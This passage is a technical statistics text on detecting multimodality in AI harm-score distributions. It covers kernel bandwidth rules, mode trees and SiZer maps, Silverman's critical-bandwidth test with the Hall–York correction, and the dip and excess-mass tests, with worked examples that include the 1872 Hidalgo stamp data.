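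For 200 scores in two equal clusters at 0.2 and 0.8, each with standard deviation 0.1, the overall standard deviation is √(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.316. The IQR is about 0.6, and 0.6/1.34 is 0.448, so the formula uses the smaller value, 0.316. Since 200^(−1/5) is 0.347, the bandwidth is 1.06 × 0.316 × 0.347, or about 0.12. Some textbooks and programs replace 1.06 with 0.9, which gives 0.10.

The constant 1.06 comes from assuming that the data form one normal cluster, so the rule treats the gap between two clusters as ordinary spread. For one of these clusters, with 100 scores, the rule would give 0.042. The bandwidth for the combined data is nearly three times as wide, but this does no harm here because both peaks remain at bandwidths up to 0.28. The extra width can matter when clusters are closer. With 200 scores in clusters at 0.39 and 0.61, again with s = 0.1, the true distribution has two modes.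 The rule gives h = 0.055, and at that bandwidth the average curve has two peaks only if the clusters are at least 0.228 apart. They are 0.22 apart, so it has one peak.

The rule can also give an unusable bandwidth of zero on harm scores. This happens when a model refuses more than 75% of the prompts and every refusal scores zero, because the IQR is then zero. The analyst can instead compute the bandwidth from the standard deviation alone, or show the refusals as a separate bar and smooth only the other scores.

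### Plug-in bandwidths, and why they can miscount peaks

A plug-in bandwidth avoids the assumption of one normal cluster. In theory, the bandwidth that minimises the average squared error of the whole curve in a large sample is

h = (0.282 / (nR))^(1/5),

where R is the area under the square of the true curve's second derivative, a measure of how sharply it bends. Narrow peaks make R large and h small. The rule of thumb uses the value of R for a normal distribution, while a plug-in method first estimates R from the data. In the example with clusters at 0.2 and 0.8, the true R is about 10,700, so a perfect estimate would give h = 0.042.

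Even the ideal bandwidth for estimating the overall distribution may be wrong for counting peaks. It minimises the error averaged over the whole scale, and a ripple in a sparse region adds almost nothing to that average but still counts as a full peak. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues warn that an automatic rule of this kind is not guaranteed to recover the modes properly.

More data don't necessarily remove spurious peaks. Geshkovski, Rigollet and Sun (2024), in *On the number of modes of Gaussian kernel density estimators*, studied curves estimated from normal data, which have one true mode. They quote an earlier result by Mammen about the number of peaks in a fixed interval around the centre. If the bandwidth h shrinks more slowly than n^(−1/5), where n is the sample size, the expected number approaches one. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, as the usual rules prescribe, the expected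 number stays bounded, but extra peaks need not disappear. Over the whole line, the expected number grows slightly faster than 1/h. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that almost all of these peaks lie on the two shoulders of the curve, where the data are sparse enough for bumps to stay separate. A fairly safe model's harm scores could have a similar sparse region, in a thin tail of partial answers.

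Another approach is to choose a bandwidth that suits the curve's slope. A peak is where the slope changes from positive to negative, and estimating a slope well takes more smoothing than estimating a height. *Bayesian taut splines for estimating the number of modes* (Chacón and Fernández Serrano, 2023) compares several automatic bandwidth choices on the 485 Mexican stamps mentioned earlier. A plug-in bandwidth designed for the curve itself gave seven peaks, one designed for its first derivative gave five, and one designed for its second derivative gave two. Two other automatic methods gave nine and eleven.

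### Two, four or seven kinds of stamp

Mexico printed its 1872 Hidalgo stamps on a mixture of papers because ordinary white paper was scarce. A stamp's value depends on how rare its paper is, and catalogues did not classify these stamps by thickness, so collectors wanted to know how many thickness groups there were. The measured thicknesses range from 0.060 to 0.131 mm.

In 1983 Wilson drew a histogram of 437 of the stamps, saw two peaks and concluded that the printers had used two kinds of paper. A smooth curve drawn from all 485 stamps also has two peaks with the rule-of-thumb bandwidth of 0.0039 mm, but it has nine with a plug-in bandwidth of 0.0012 mm.

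Izenman and Sommer turned to a formal test in 1988. They used Silverman's critical-bandwidth test, which rejects a given number of modes if the data need unusually heavy smoothing to get down to that number. An analyst starts with one mode and adds another after each rejection. Fisher and Marron applied a related test in 2001, and Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues later applied their own excess-mass test, which measures how much of the probability is concentrated in separate peaks. The p-values were:

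| Modes under the null hypothesis | Silverman's test, 100 resamples | Silverman's test, 500 resamples | Fisher and Marron's test | Excess-mass test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.394 | 0.04 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.090 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.506 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.574 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.566 |
| 7 | 0.44 | 0.488 | 0.06 | 0.376 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.346 | 0.01 | 0.886 |
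| 9 | 0.82 | 0.614 | 0.06 | 0.808 |

The second column gives Izenman and Sommer's p-values. They knew the test tends to reject too rarely, so they kept adding modes until the p-value was above 0.4, and arrived at seven. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, they would have stopped at three modes. When Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues repeated the test with 500 resamples, the 0.05 cut-off gave two. Their results are also inconsistent, because the test does not reject "at most two modes" but firmly rejects "at most six", although any distribution with at most two modes also has at most six.

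The excess-mass test stops at four modes. This is the most credible of these results, because in simulations by Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues, only the excess-mass test, out of the three, rejected a true null hypothesis of two modes at close to the stated rate. But they were evaluating their own test, and its result also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.01 instead of 0.05, it would have stopped at two modes.

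The smallest bandwidth that leaves four peaks is 0.0028 mm, and the smallest that leaves seven is 0.0015 mm. Two of the extra peaks, near 0.12 and 0.13 mm, come from a few unusually thick stamps. Izenman and Sommer could not explain these two peaks and thought they might be artefacts.

Rounding makes the small bandwidths especially doubtful, because the measurements are in steps of 0.001 mm and the plug-in bandwidth is barely wider than one step. *Large-Scale Mode Identification and Data-Driven Sciences* (2015) finds two modes, near 0.077 and 0.097 mm, and attributes the many spurious modes that mixture models find in this dataset to rounding. *Using Spacing to Detect Multi-Modality* (2026) looks for unusually wide gaps between neighbouring measurements, which indicate an antimode. Only one peak in the spacing passed its tests, near 0.086 mm (p = 0.001 and 0.002), which would divide the stamps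 into two groups. The paper cautions that rounding makes the peaks hard to locate.

Nobody has settled the question. Watermarks on 29 of the stamps show that there were at least two kinds of paper, but kinds of similar thickness could share a mode. Izenman and Sommer found seven modes in the data, but then fitted a mixture of three normal components. *Modelling the distribution of stamp paper thickness via finite normal mixtures* (Basford, McLachlan and York, 1997) investigated this apparent conflict by fitting components with equal variances.

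### How 500 points appeared to have 772 modes

Zhang and Wang generated 500 points from two normal clusters, with 20% of the points centred at −2 and 80% at 2, and a standard deviation of 0.3 in each. Their own package found two modes. The nmodes function in the statistical language R found 772 with R's default bandwidth. Another automatic bandwidth gave between 744 and 1,113 modes in five random samples. Zhang and Wang attribute the extra modes to severe undersmoothing in the tail of the larger cluster, and call this a fundamental limitation of automatic bandwidths for clusters of unequal size.

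Undersmoothing cannot explain a density estimate with more modes than data points. In one dimension, a sum of n normal curves has at most n modes because, as Geshkovski and colleagues recount, each added curve raises the count by at most one. A density estimate that uses a normal kernel on 500 points therefore has at most 500 modes at any bandwidth.

R's default bandwidth wasn't unusually small either. R uses 0.9 in the rule of thumb where Zhang and Wang use 1.06, so its bandwidth for this mixture is about 0.118 and theirs is 0.139. The 1.06 rule would give 0.096 for the 400 points in the larger cluster alone, so by that standard R slightly oversmoothed the cluster.

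Numerical error is a much more likely cause. *multimode* (Ameijeiras-Alonso, Crujeiras and Rodríguez-Casal, 2018), the paper on the R package that contains nmodes, explains that the function calculates the curve at equally spaced grid points, and its example uses 32,768 of them. In the empty gap between the clusters, the true height of the curve drops below 10⁻¹⁷. Computers normally store about 16 significant digits, so rounding errors there can be larger than the curve. The computed heights then vary at random, and a program that counts every point higher than its neighbours as a mode will count false ones. In purely random noise, about a third of the points are higher than both neighbours, so about 2,300 noisy grid points, or 7% of the grid, would be enough to produce 772 false modes.

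The analyst can catch such errors by discarding any reported mode that has no data point within one bandwidth, h, or that is lower than 0.242/(nh), which is about 0.004 in this example. The curve must bend downwards at a peak, and a normal bump bends downwards only within h of its centre, so every real peak has at least one data point within that distance. That point alone adds at least 0.242/(nh) to the height of the curve.

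### Showing many bandwidths at once

A mode tree shows how the peaks change across a wide range of bandwidths, so an analyst can avoid relying on a single one. It has the score on the horizontal axis and the bandwidth on the vertical axis, with the largest bandwidth at the top. A line traces the position of each peak, and a horizontal dashed line marks where one peak splits into two. For the five scores above, the tree has one line at h = 0.3, two at 0.1 and five at 0.03. A long line means the peak persists over many bandwidths. In the stamp data, the main peak stays between 0.0765 and 0.0793 mm and the second between 0.0986 and 0.1011 mm.

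A mode tree doesn't show whether a peak would reappear in a new sample. A mode forest addresses this by resampling the original data with replacement many times, making a tree for each resample, and shading the places where peaks appear most often. For the stamps, it suggests at least seven modes. However, Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues warn that a few atypical data points can leave a dark trace because the same points recur across resamples, and they give the very dark area near 0.06 mm as an example.

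A SiZer map (short for "significant zero crossings") uses the same two axes but tests the slope of the smoothed curve. At each score and bandwidth, the program calculates a confidence interval for the slope. It colours the point blue if the whole interval is above zero, red if the whole interval is below zero, and purple if the interval includes zero. Reading from left to right at a given bandwidth, blue followed by red marks a significant peak.

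Grey marks places with too little data. The program counts the scores near each point, with a weight of 1 for a score exactly at the point, 0.61 for a score one bandwidth away and 0.14 for a score two bandwidths away. If the weighted count is below a chosen minimum, usually 5, the point is grey. This often happens in the gap between two clusters. For the 200 scores clustered at 0.2 and 0.8, the expected count at 0.5 is about 22 with the rule-of-thumb bandwidth of 0.12, but only 1.7 with a bandwidth of 0.042. A grey gap is not evidence against bimodality, since the rise and fall on either side can still show two peaks.

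The result depends on how the program calculates the intervals. On the stamp data, Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues found at most one mode with each of two methods based on normal approximations. With a bootstrap method, which estimates uncertainty by resampling, they found between one and five, depending on the bandwidth. With a stricter bootstrap, which accounts for testing at every score and bandwidth together, they found between one and three. An evaluator should report which method produced the map.

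*Nonparametric Inference For Density Modes* (2013) uses a more compact graph, which shows the total number of peaks and the number of significant peaks at each bandwidth. If the total rises quickly as the bandwidth shrinks while the number of significant peaks stays at two, most of the extra peaks are probably noise.

None of these displays can put an upper limit on the number of modes, because the true distribution may have further peaks too small for the sample to reveal. Chacón and Fernández Serrano cite a result by Donoho showing that no upper limit can be given at a stated level of confidence without assumptions about the shape of the distribution. Without such assumptions, an evaluator can find evidence that there are at least two modes, but not that there are exactly two.

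### When the curve spills past 0 and 1

Harm scores range from 0 to 1, but a normal bump extends in both directions without limit. Half of the bump for a score of 0 lies below the scale. Model A from the start of the report scored only 0s and 1s, so half of the area under its curve would lie at impossible scores. When h is 0.3, 28% of the area lies outside the scale even for the five scores used above, none of which is 0 or 1.

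Spill-over can also move a peak. Suppose a model's scores follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2, so they are most concentrated at 0 and become rarer as they rise. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the average smoothed curve peaks at a score of about 0.10. An evaluator might conclude that the model typically gives a little help, even though its most common behaviour is to give none.

One solution is to cut the curve off at the ends and rescale it so that its area is 1 again. Chacón and Fernández Serrano do this, cutting at the smallest and largest observations. Rescaling corrects the area but leaves the false peak at 0.10, because it multiplies every height by the same number.

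Reflection usually works better for a peak at the edge. The analyst folds the spilled area back onto the scale, using

f_R(x) = f(x) + f(−x) + f(2 − x)

for x between 0 and 1. The second term returns what spilled below 0, and the third returns what spilled above 1. In the exponential example, this moves the peak back to 0. Reflection also makes the curve level at both ends, so the program must check the endpoints separately. A program that only looks for points higher than the neighbours on both sides would miss the peak at 0.

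## Silverman's critical-bandwidth test and its bootstrap

Silverman's test measures how much the estimated density curve of the scores must be smoothed before it has a single peak. The amount of smoothing is set by the bandwidth. Two large groups far apart keep separate peaks until the bandwidth is large, while chance bumps merge at much smaller bandwidths, so a larger required bandwidth is stronger evidence for a second peak. To judge whether the required bandwidth is unusually large, the test generates new samples from a one-peaked version of the data and finds how much smoothing they need.

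### Finding the critical bandwidth

*On a Test for Multimodality Based on Kernel Density Estimates* (Silverman, 1981) defines the critical bandwidth h_k as the smallest bandwidth at which the kernel density estimate has at most k modes. Silverman uses h_k to test the null hypothesis that the true distribution has at most k modes. To test whether harm scores have more than one mode, we set k to 1, so h₁ is the smallest bandwidth at which the estimate has only one peak.

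The density estimate for the five scores from the previous section, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9, has two peaks at a bandwidth of 0.1 and one at 0.3, so h₁ is between those bandwidths. A program tries the midpoint, 0.2, and finds two peaks. It then tries 0.25, which still gives two, and 0.275, which gives one. If it keeps halving the gap, it settles at about 0.26.

This search relies on the normal kernel because, with that kernel, the number of peaks never rises as the bandwidth grows. Increasing the bandwidth from h to a larger value H is the same as blurring the existing curve with a normal curve of standard deviation √(H² − h²). This blurring can't increase the number of times the slope changes sign, so it can't create a new peak.

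*Bump hunting with non-Gaussian kernels* shows that increasing the bandwidth can add peaks when the kernel isn't Gaussian. Its example uses scores at −1, 0 and 1 and the Epanechnikov kernel, a parabola proportional to 1 − z² that is cut off at a distance of one bandwidth. At a bandwidth of 0.4, the three bumps don't touch, so there are three peaks. At 0.6, neighbouring bumps overlap around the halfway points. The sum of two downward parabolas is another downward parabola, with its top halfway between the two scores. This creates false peaks at −0.5 and 0.5, bringing the total to five. More smoothing reduces the total to three and then one.

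With such kernels, the analyst can define h₁ as the bandwidth above which the curve always has a single peak. The paper shows that this definition works for testing for one mode but is less suitable for two or more. The normal kernel avoids the problem for any number of modes.

### How much smoothing two clusters need

As the previous section showed, two equal normal clusters with standard deviation s and centres a distance d apart merge into one peak when d = 2√(s² + h²). Solving for h gives the critical bandwidth in a very large sample:

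h₁ = √(d²/4 − s²).

For clusters at 0.2 and 0.8 with s = 0.1, the formula gives √(0.09 − 0.01), or about 0.28. If d is 2s or less, the distribution already has one mode and the formula doesn't apply.

Clusters of unequal size merge at a smaller bandwidth. With the same centres and spread, the critical bandwidth is about 0.24 for a 55:45 split and 0.20 for a 70:30 split. Even a sample from a balanced mixture rarely gives exactly 0.28, because 200 random draws might easily split 107 to 93, which lowers the value to about 0.25.

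Silverman proved that, under certain conditions on the shape of the distribution, h_k shrinks to zero as the sample grows if the null hypothesis is true, but stays above some positive value if it is false. Mammen, Marron and Fisher (1992) worked out how fast it shrinks in *Some asymptotics for multimodality tests based on kernel density estimates*. According to Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues, they found that h_k falls in proportion to n^(−1/5), the same rate as the rule-of-thumb bandwidth. With enough data, the 0.28 from two real clusters will therefore be clearly larger than the value for one-peaked data.

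### The smoothed bootstrap

To judge whether a critical bandwidth is large, the analyst needs to know what one-peaked data of the same size would give. An ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores, doesn't answer this, because if the scores form two clusters then the resamples usually will too. Silverman instead draws samples from the smooth curve at h₁, the least-smoothed version of the data that still has one peak. This is called a smoothed bootstrap, and the test has five steps:

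1. Find h₁ for the n observed scores.
2. Pick n of the scores at random, with replacement, and add a separate random number to each, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation h₁. This is the same as drawing n values from the curve at h₁.
3. Shrink the new sample to undo the extra spread. The added noise raises the variance from σ² to σ² + h₁², so multiply each value's distance from the mean by 1/√(1 + h₁²/σ²).
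4. Find the critical bandwidth of the new sample, h₁*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, for example 999. The p-value is the share of new samples in which h₁* is greater than h₁.

In the example with equal clusters at 0.2 and 0.8, σ² is 0.10 and h₁² is 0.08, so the multiplier in step 3 is 1/√1.8, or 0.745. Suppose the program picks a score of 0.8 and adds noise of −0.1, giving 0.7, which is 0.2 above the mean of 0.5. Shrinking reduces that distance to 0.149, so the final value is about 0.65. Without this step, the new samples would be about 34% wider than the data and would need 34% more smoothing, which would make the p-value too large.

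Step 4 is slow if the program searches for h₁* separately for every new sample, but it can avoid these searches. Extra smoothing never adds a peak, so h₁* is greater than h₁ exactly when the new sample's curve still has more than one peak at h₁. The program therefore only has to compute each new curve once, at the original h₁, and count its peaks. If 20 of 999 curves have more than one peak, the p-value is 0.02.

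The p-value varies a little from run to run. With 999 bootstrap samples and a true value near 0.05, its standard error is about 0.007, so a result of 0.045 could easily be above the 0.05 cut-off in another run. The evaluator should choose the number of samples and the random seed in advance, and use more samples if the result is close to the cut-off.

### Why the test rejects too rarely

At the critical bandwidth, the second peak has only just disappeared, leaving a shoulder where the curve levels off at a single point and then continues in the same direction. Most one-peaked distributions have no such point. A sample drawn from a curve with a shoulder can easily show a second peak there, so it tends to need more smoothing than a sample from the true distribution. This makes h₁* too large and the p-value too high.

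Silverman argued that a shoulder makes the critical bandwidth shrink more slowly, roughly as n^(−1/7) instead of n^(−1/5), but expected the difference to be very slight in practice. It mattered a great deal in simulations by Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues, where the test almost never rejected unimodality for one-peaked data, even with 1,000 scores.

More data don't solve the problem, because the distribution of h₁ depends on how sharply the true density bends at its peak, and the curve at h₁ estimates this poorly. The variance of a second derivative estimated from a smooth curve is proportional to 1/(nh⁵). If h shrinks as n^(−1/5), then nh⁵ stays constant, and the estimate is no more precise with a million scores than with a thousand. According to *Bump hunting with non-Gaussian kernels*, the test's false-alarm rate therefore settles at a value different from the stated one. If the distribution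 has more than one mode, though, the chance of rejecting unimodality approaches 1 as the sample grows.

### The Hall and York correction

In 2001, Hall and York proposed a correction to the test for one mode, and Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues describe it in their paper on the R package multimode. The analyst chooses a fixed interval on the score scale and counts only the modes inside it, so h₁ becomes the smallest bandwidth that leaves exactly one mode in the interval. The test then compares h₁* with λh₁ instead of h₁, where λ is a correction factor slightly above 1. It rejects the hypothesis of one mode at significance level α if h₁* is at most λh₁ in at least a fraction 1 − α of the bootstrap samples. The correction also omits the shrinking in step 3.

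The factor comes from a formula that approximates results for large samples:

λ = (0.94029α³ − 1.59914α² + 0.17695α + 0.48971) / (α³ − 1.77793α² + 0.36162α + 0.42423).

| Significance level α | Correction factor λ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.15 |
| 0.05 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 1.11 |

In terms of the shortcut, the program counts peaks at a bandwidth 13% wider than h₁ when α is 0.05. Suppose that 80 of 999 sampled curves have more than one peak at h₁, but only 30 do at 1.13h₁. Without the correction, the share is 8% and the test doesn't reject. With it, the share is 3% and the test does. (Inside a fixed interval, extra smoothing can occasionally add a peak even with a normal kernel, for instance when a peak drifts in from outside, but the chance of this goes to zero in large samples.)

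One factor is enough for every one-peaked distribution because the unknown shape cancels out. In large samples, h₁ is proportional to

c = f(t)^(1/5) / |f″(t)|^(2/5),

where t is the position of the mode, f(t) is the height of the density there and f″(t) is its second derivative. Since h₁* is proportional to nearly the same quantity, the ratio h₁*/h₁ behaves in the same way whatever c is.

Hall and York also suggested a slower method that takes the sample size into account. The analyst simulates many one-peaked datasets the same size as the real one, runs the bootstrap on each, and picks the factor that makes the test reject in 5% of them. They reported that drawing the simulated data from a normal distribution works well in practice.

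The theory assumes that the density is rising at the lower end of the interval and falling at the upper end. Harm scores on the obvious interval, 0 to 1, break this assumption if the model refuses most prompts, because the scores are then densest at 0. The evaluator can report the refusals separately and test the remaining scores, but should still check whether those are piled up near 0. As with the other choices, the evaluator should fix the interval in advance, because moving an end point can include or exclude a peak.

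### Why the correction doesn't extend to two modes against three

An evaluator who has rejected one mode may want to know whether two are enough. Silverman's test can be run with k = 2 by sampling from the curve at h₂, but the Hall and York correction no longer works. A distribution with two modes also has an antimode, and each of these three turning points has its own value of c. The critical bandwidth depends on the ratios between these values, so they don't cancel. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues count 2k − 2 unknown ratios, which is zero for one mode, two for two modes and four for three.

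These ratios can differ a lot between models. For a well-separated normal cluster that contains a share p of the scores, the formula for c simplifies to

c = s / (0.399p)^(1/5).

Suppose 70% of one model's scores form a tight cluster with s = 0.05 and the other 30% form a looser one with s = 0.10. The looser cluster's c is about 2.4 times as large, so chance is more likely to produce an extra peak there. If a second model has the same split but s = 0.05 in both clusters, the ratio is only 1.2. No single correction factor would be right for both models, and the analyst doesn't know the ratio in advance. Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues therefore advise against using the correction for more than one mode. Their own test, covered in the next section, estimates the unknown quantities from the data.

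Analysts can estimate the number of modes by raising k one step at a time. Neville and Brownstein (2018), in *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS*, recommend stopping at the first k the test does not reject. They warn against trying a larger k after that, because a distribution with at most one mode also has at most two, so data consistent with the first claim are also consistent with the second. The uncorrected test can still reject a larger k after failing to reject a smaller one, as it did with the stamp data.

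### How a few isolated scores can decide the result

A single score far from the rest forms its own small peak, and removing that peak can take a lot of smoothing. Suppose 199 scores form a normal cluster at 0.2 with s = 0.05, and one response scores 0.8. The critical bandwidth, h₁, at which the two peaks merge is about 0.13, roughly seven times the rule-of-thumb bandwidth of 0.018 for the main cluster. If the scores were evenly split between clusters at 0.2 and 0.8, h₁ would be about 0.30, so one response produces nearly half the critical bandwidth that a group of 100 would.

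The bootstrap doesn't compensate for this. At a bandwidth of 0.13, the curve is almost a single wide bell, and the samples drawn from it have a standard deviation of about 0.065 after shrinking. They need far less smoothing than 0.13 to produce a single peak, so the uncorrected test would almost certainly reject unimodality because of one response. That response may be important, but one score isn't enough to show that the model has a second group of answers.

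Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested for two modes. Silverman's test rejected too rarely on a simulated distribution with two narrow clusters near the ends of the scale. They then moved 4% of the probability into two broad components spread across the scale. The distribution still had two modes, but the test rejected much more often than its stated rate. A model that nearly always either refuses or answers in full, with a few partial answers in between, would produce scores with this shape.

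Restricting the test to an interval helps only if the isolated scores lie outside it. On a scale from 0 to 1, an isolated score of 0.8 is a valid observation inside the interval. The best check is to read the isolated responses and repeat the test without them. If the result changes, the evaluator should report both results and the number of responses removed.

A long tail can also hide a real second group. Zhang and Wang simulated the body sizes of 300 species, 60% small and 40% large. They drew each group from a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, with centres at 1.5 and 3.0 and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. Two peaks would be obvious on that scale. On the original scale, the group means were about 4.9 and 23.2, and Silverman's test did not reject unimodality at conventional levels. The large group had a long upper tail with few points, and the smoothed samples probably needed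 heavy smoothing there too, so the real gap did not stand out.

### Flat stretches

Silverman's proof assumes that the density has no flat stretch. Some models' scores could easily violate this assumption, including those of Model B from the start of the report, which are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.4. *Flatness-Robust Critical Bandwidth* (Kostyshak, 2025) explains two ways a flat stretch can cause problems for the test.

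Where the true density is flat, random variation creates ripples in the estimated curve, and removing them takes a lot of smoothing. That much smoothing can also remove a real trough elsewhere on the scale. The critical bandwidth is then the same as it would be without the trough, and the test misses the second mode.

Flat stretches in the true density can also cause false alarms. At the critical bandwidth, the estimated curve slopes gently over these stretches. Samples drawn from it therefore need less smoothing than the original data did, and the p-value is too small. Kostyshak simulated a related test, which checks whether a regression line ever turns downwards. When the true line was completely flat, the test rejected in 13% to 15% of samples of up to 2,000 points, even though its stated rate was 5% and it used the Hall and York correction.

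His solution is to first estimate the slope, with a confidence band that covers the whole curve, and then run the test only on the stretches where the band excludes zero. In the simulations, this kept false alarms on flat functions to about 5% or less. His R package, frcbstats, is for regression curves, so an evaluator would have to adapt the method to densities and check how well it works. For scores that look flat-topped, a simpler precaution is to simulate evenly spread data of the same size and see how often the chosen test rejects.

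### What k means in different programs

Programs for this test differ in their defaults and in how they label the number of modes. The table shows how to request the critical bandwidth that leaves one peak.

| Program | Setting for one peak | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| silvermantest (R) and the SAS macro based on it | k = 1 (the default) | The Hall and York correction is off unless the user turns it on |
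| multimode (R) | mod0 = 1 | Entering finite limits switches to the Hall and York bandwidth |
| critband (Python) | apparently k = 2 | The documentation describes k = 2 as "at most two modes" |

Neville and Brownstein's SAS macro offers the correction only for k = 1 and uses 999 bootstrap samples by default. In multimode, an evaluator might enter limits of 0 and 1 to describe the scale, without realising that this changes the statistic. The package's modetest function offers several tests, including some based on excess mass, so a report should name the test as well as the function.

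The labels in critband are more confusing. Zhang and Wang define h_k as Silverman does, so k = 2 should give the smallest bandwidth that leaves at most two modes. However, their published values are close to those from the square-root formula, which gives the bandwidth that leaves one mode. The table compares the published values with the formula for their examples with equal, clearly separated clusters.

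| Cluster centres | Standard deviation of each cluster | Formula for one peak | critband's average with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and 2 | 0.3 | 1.98 | 1.86 |
| −1 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| −5 and 5 | 0.5 | 4.97 | 4.68 |
| −3 and 3 | 0.8 | 2.89 | 2.69 |
| −2 and 2 | 0.5 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

The package's values are 6% to 9% below the formula's. Slightly uneven samples and the way the program counts faint modes could each explain part of the shortfall. But the values are much too large to be the smallest bandwidths that leave at most two modes. In the first example, Zhang and Wang found two modes at the rule-of-thumb bandwidth of about 0.65, so the smallest bandwidth that leaves at most two can't be more than that, but they report 1.86.

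The same thing happens with three clusters, centred at −3, 0 and 3. The curve has three modes at the rule-of-thumb bandwidth of about 0.77, but the package gives a critical bandwidth of 1.38 for k = 3. At about 1.4, the three modes merge into one. Both results make sense if the package finds the smallest bandwidth that leaves fewer than k modes.

A small test can show whether a program computes the critical bandwidth for one peak or for two. The analyst generates 200 scores in two equal clusters at 0.2 and 0.8, with s = 0.1, and runs the program on them. A result of about 0.25 to 0.28 means the program smoothed the data until one peak remained, while a result below 0.12 means it stopped at two.

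## The dip test and the excess-mass tests

Silverman's test uses a smoothed curve, and one isolated response can decide its result. The dip test and the excess-mass tests compute their statistic directly from the scores, without a bandwidth. Most of them still smooth the data later to estimate how large the statistic would be if there were only one peak.

### The dip statistic

The cumulative distribution function F(x) gives the share of scores at or below x, so it rises from 0 to 1 across the scale. Its slope at each score equals the density there, so F is convex (gets steeper) where the density rises and concave (flattens out) where the density falls. If the distribution has one mode, F is convex up to the mode and concave after it. If it has two modes, F is convex, then concave, then convex, then concave.

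The cumulative curve of a sample of n scores is a staircase that rises by 1/n at each score. *The Dip Test of Unimodality* (Hartigan and Hartigan, 1985) compares this staircase with the cumulative curves of one-peaked distributions. The dip is the largest vertical gap between the staircase and whichever of these curves makes that gap smallest.

The dip is the smallest distance d for which a convex-then-concave curve fits between one copy of the staircase shifted up by d and another shifted down by d. A program builds that curve from two pieces, which Maechler and Ringach (2025) describe in *Hartigan's Dip Test Statistic for Unimodality*, the manual for the R package diptest. It uses the greatest convex minorant to the left of the peak. This is the highest convex curve that never rises above the staircase, like a string pulled tight underneath. It uses the least concave majorant to the right,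 which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below the staircase. The program starts with the whole range as the possible location of the peak and narrows it step by step.

The cumulative distribution of n scores rises in steps of at least 1/n. A smooth curve can't be closer than half a step to both the top and the bottom of a step, so the dip is never below 1/(2n). The largest possible value is 0.25 (Mächler, *Dip Test Distributions, P-values, and other Explorations*), which occurs when half the scores have one value and half have another. *On Bactrian glitch-size distributions* wrongly gives the range as zero to one, which makes its dip of 0.053 look smaller than it is.

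### An example with two blocks

Suppose half of a model's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 0.2 and the other half evenly from 0.8 to 1. F climbs to 0.5 at a score of 0.2, stays there until 0.8 and then climbs to 1. A one-peaked distribution that comes as close as possible is an even spread from −0.3 to 1.3, with a density of 1/1.6, or 0.625. (The test doesn't require the comparison curve to stay on the harm scale.)

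| Score | F for the two blocks | Even spread from −0.3 to 1.3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6875 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8125 | 0.1875 |

The gap is never larger than 0.1875, and no other one-peaked distribution does better. If a curve stays within d of F, it puts at most 2d of its probability in the empty stretch and at least 0.5 − 2d in each block. A one-peaked density can't be lower in the middle than in both blocks, so its average height in the middle must be at least as great as in one of them:

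2d/0.6 ≥ (0.5 − 2d)/0.2.

Solving this gives d ≥ 0.1875, so the dip is exactly 0.1875.

The uniform distribution appears here only because it is one of the nearest one-peaked distributions. Di Martino, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Polarization*, describe the dip statistic as the largest difference between the data and a uniform distribution, which is wrong in general. For example, if the density of scores falls linearly from 2 at a score of 0 to zero at a score of 1, the cumulative curve is 2x − x², which differs from a uniform distribution's on the same scale by up to 0.25. But the density has only one peak, so its dip is zero.

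### Excess mass

In 1991, Müller and Sawitzki arrived at an equivalent statistic by a different route, which also works for more than one mode. They treated a mode as a place where probability is concentrated. Draw a horizontal line across the density at height L and keep only the area above it. This area is the excess mass. If C is the set of scores where the density is at least L, the excess mass is

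E(L) = P(C) − L × length(C),

where P(C) is the share of responses with scores in C.

To turn this into a test, Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues explain, Müller and Sawitzki limited how many intervals could be used to capture the excess mass. With k separate intervals C₁ to C_k, the most they can capture is

E_k(L) = max of [P(C₁) − L × length(C₁)] + … + [P(C_k) − L × length(C_k)].

If the density has one peak, a single interval captures everything above the line, and a second adds nothing. If it has two, a line drawn between the trough and the peaks leaves two separate areas. A single interval must either miss one of them or stretch across the trough, where it loses more than it gains. The statistic is the most that one extra interval can add at any level:

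Δ = max over L of [E_{k+1}(L) − E_k(L)].

A test for one mode uses k = 1, so it compares two intervals with one. In a sample, P is the share of scores in an interval, and each interval starts and ends at an observed score.

In the two-block example, the density is 2.5 inside each block. For any L up to 2.5, two intervals capture 1 − 0.4L by covering one block each. A single interval captures 0.5 − 0.2L if it covers one block, or 1 − L if it covers the whole scale.

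| Level L | Two intervals | One interval | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 (whole scale) | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 (whole scale) | 0.30 |
| 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.375 (either choice) | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 (one block) | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.10 (one block) | 0.10 |

The difference rises as 0.6L until L = 0.625, then falls as 0.5 − 0.2L. Its largest value is therefore 0.375, exactly twice the dip of 0.1875. The same factor of two holds for every dataset when k = 1, so the two statistics give the same test. An analyst should still check which one a program reports before comparing it with a published table.

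The excess-mass statistic here is 0.375, which means that 37.5% of the responses would have to move before the second peak disappeared. Trimming the left block down to a density of 0.625 frees that share of the responses, which is just enough to fill the empty stretch to the same height. The result has one peak, in the right block.

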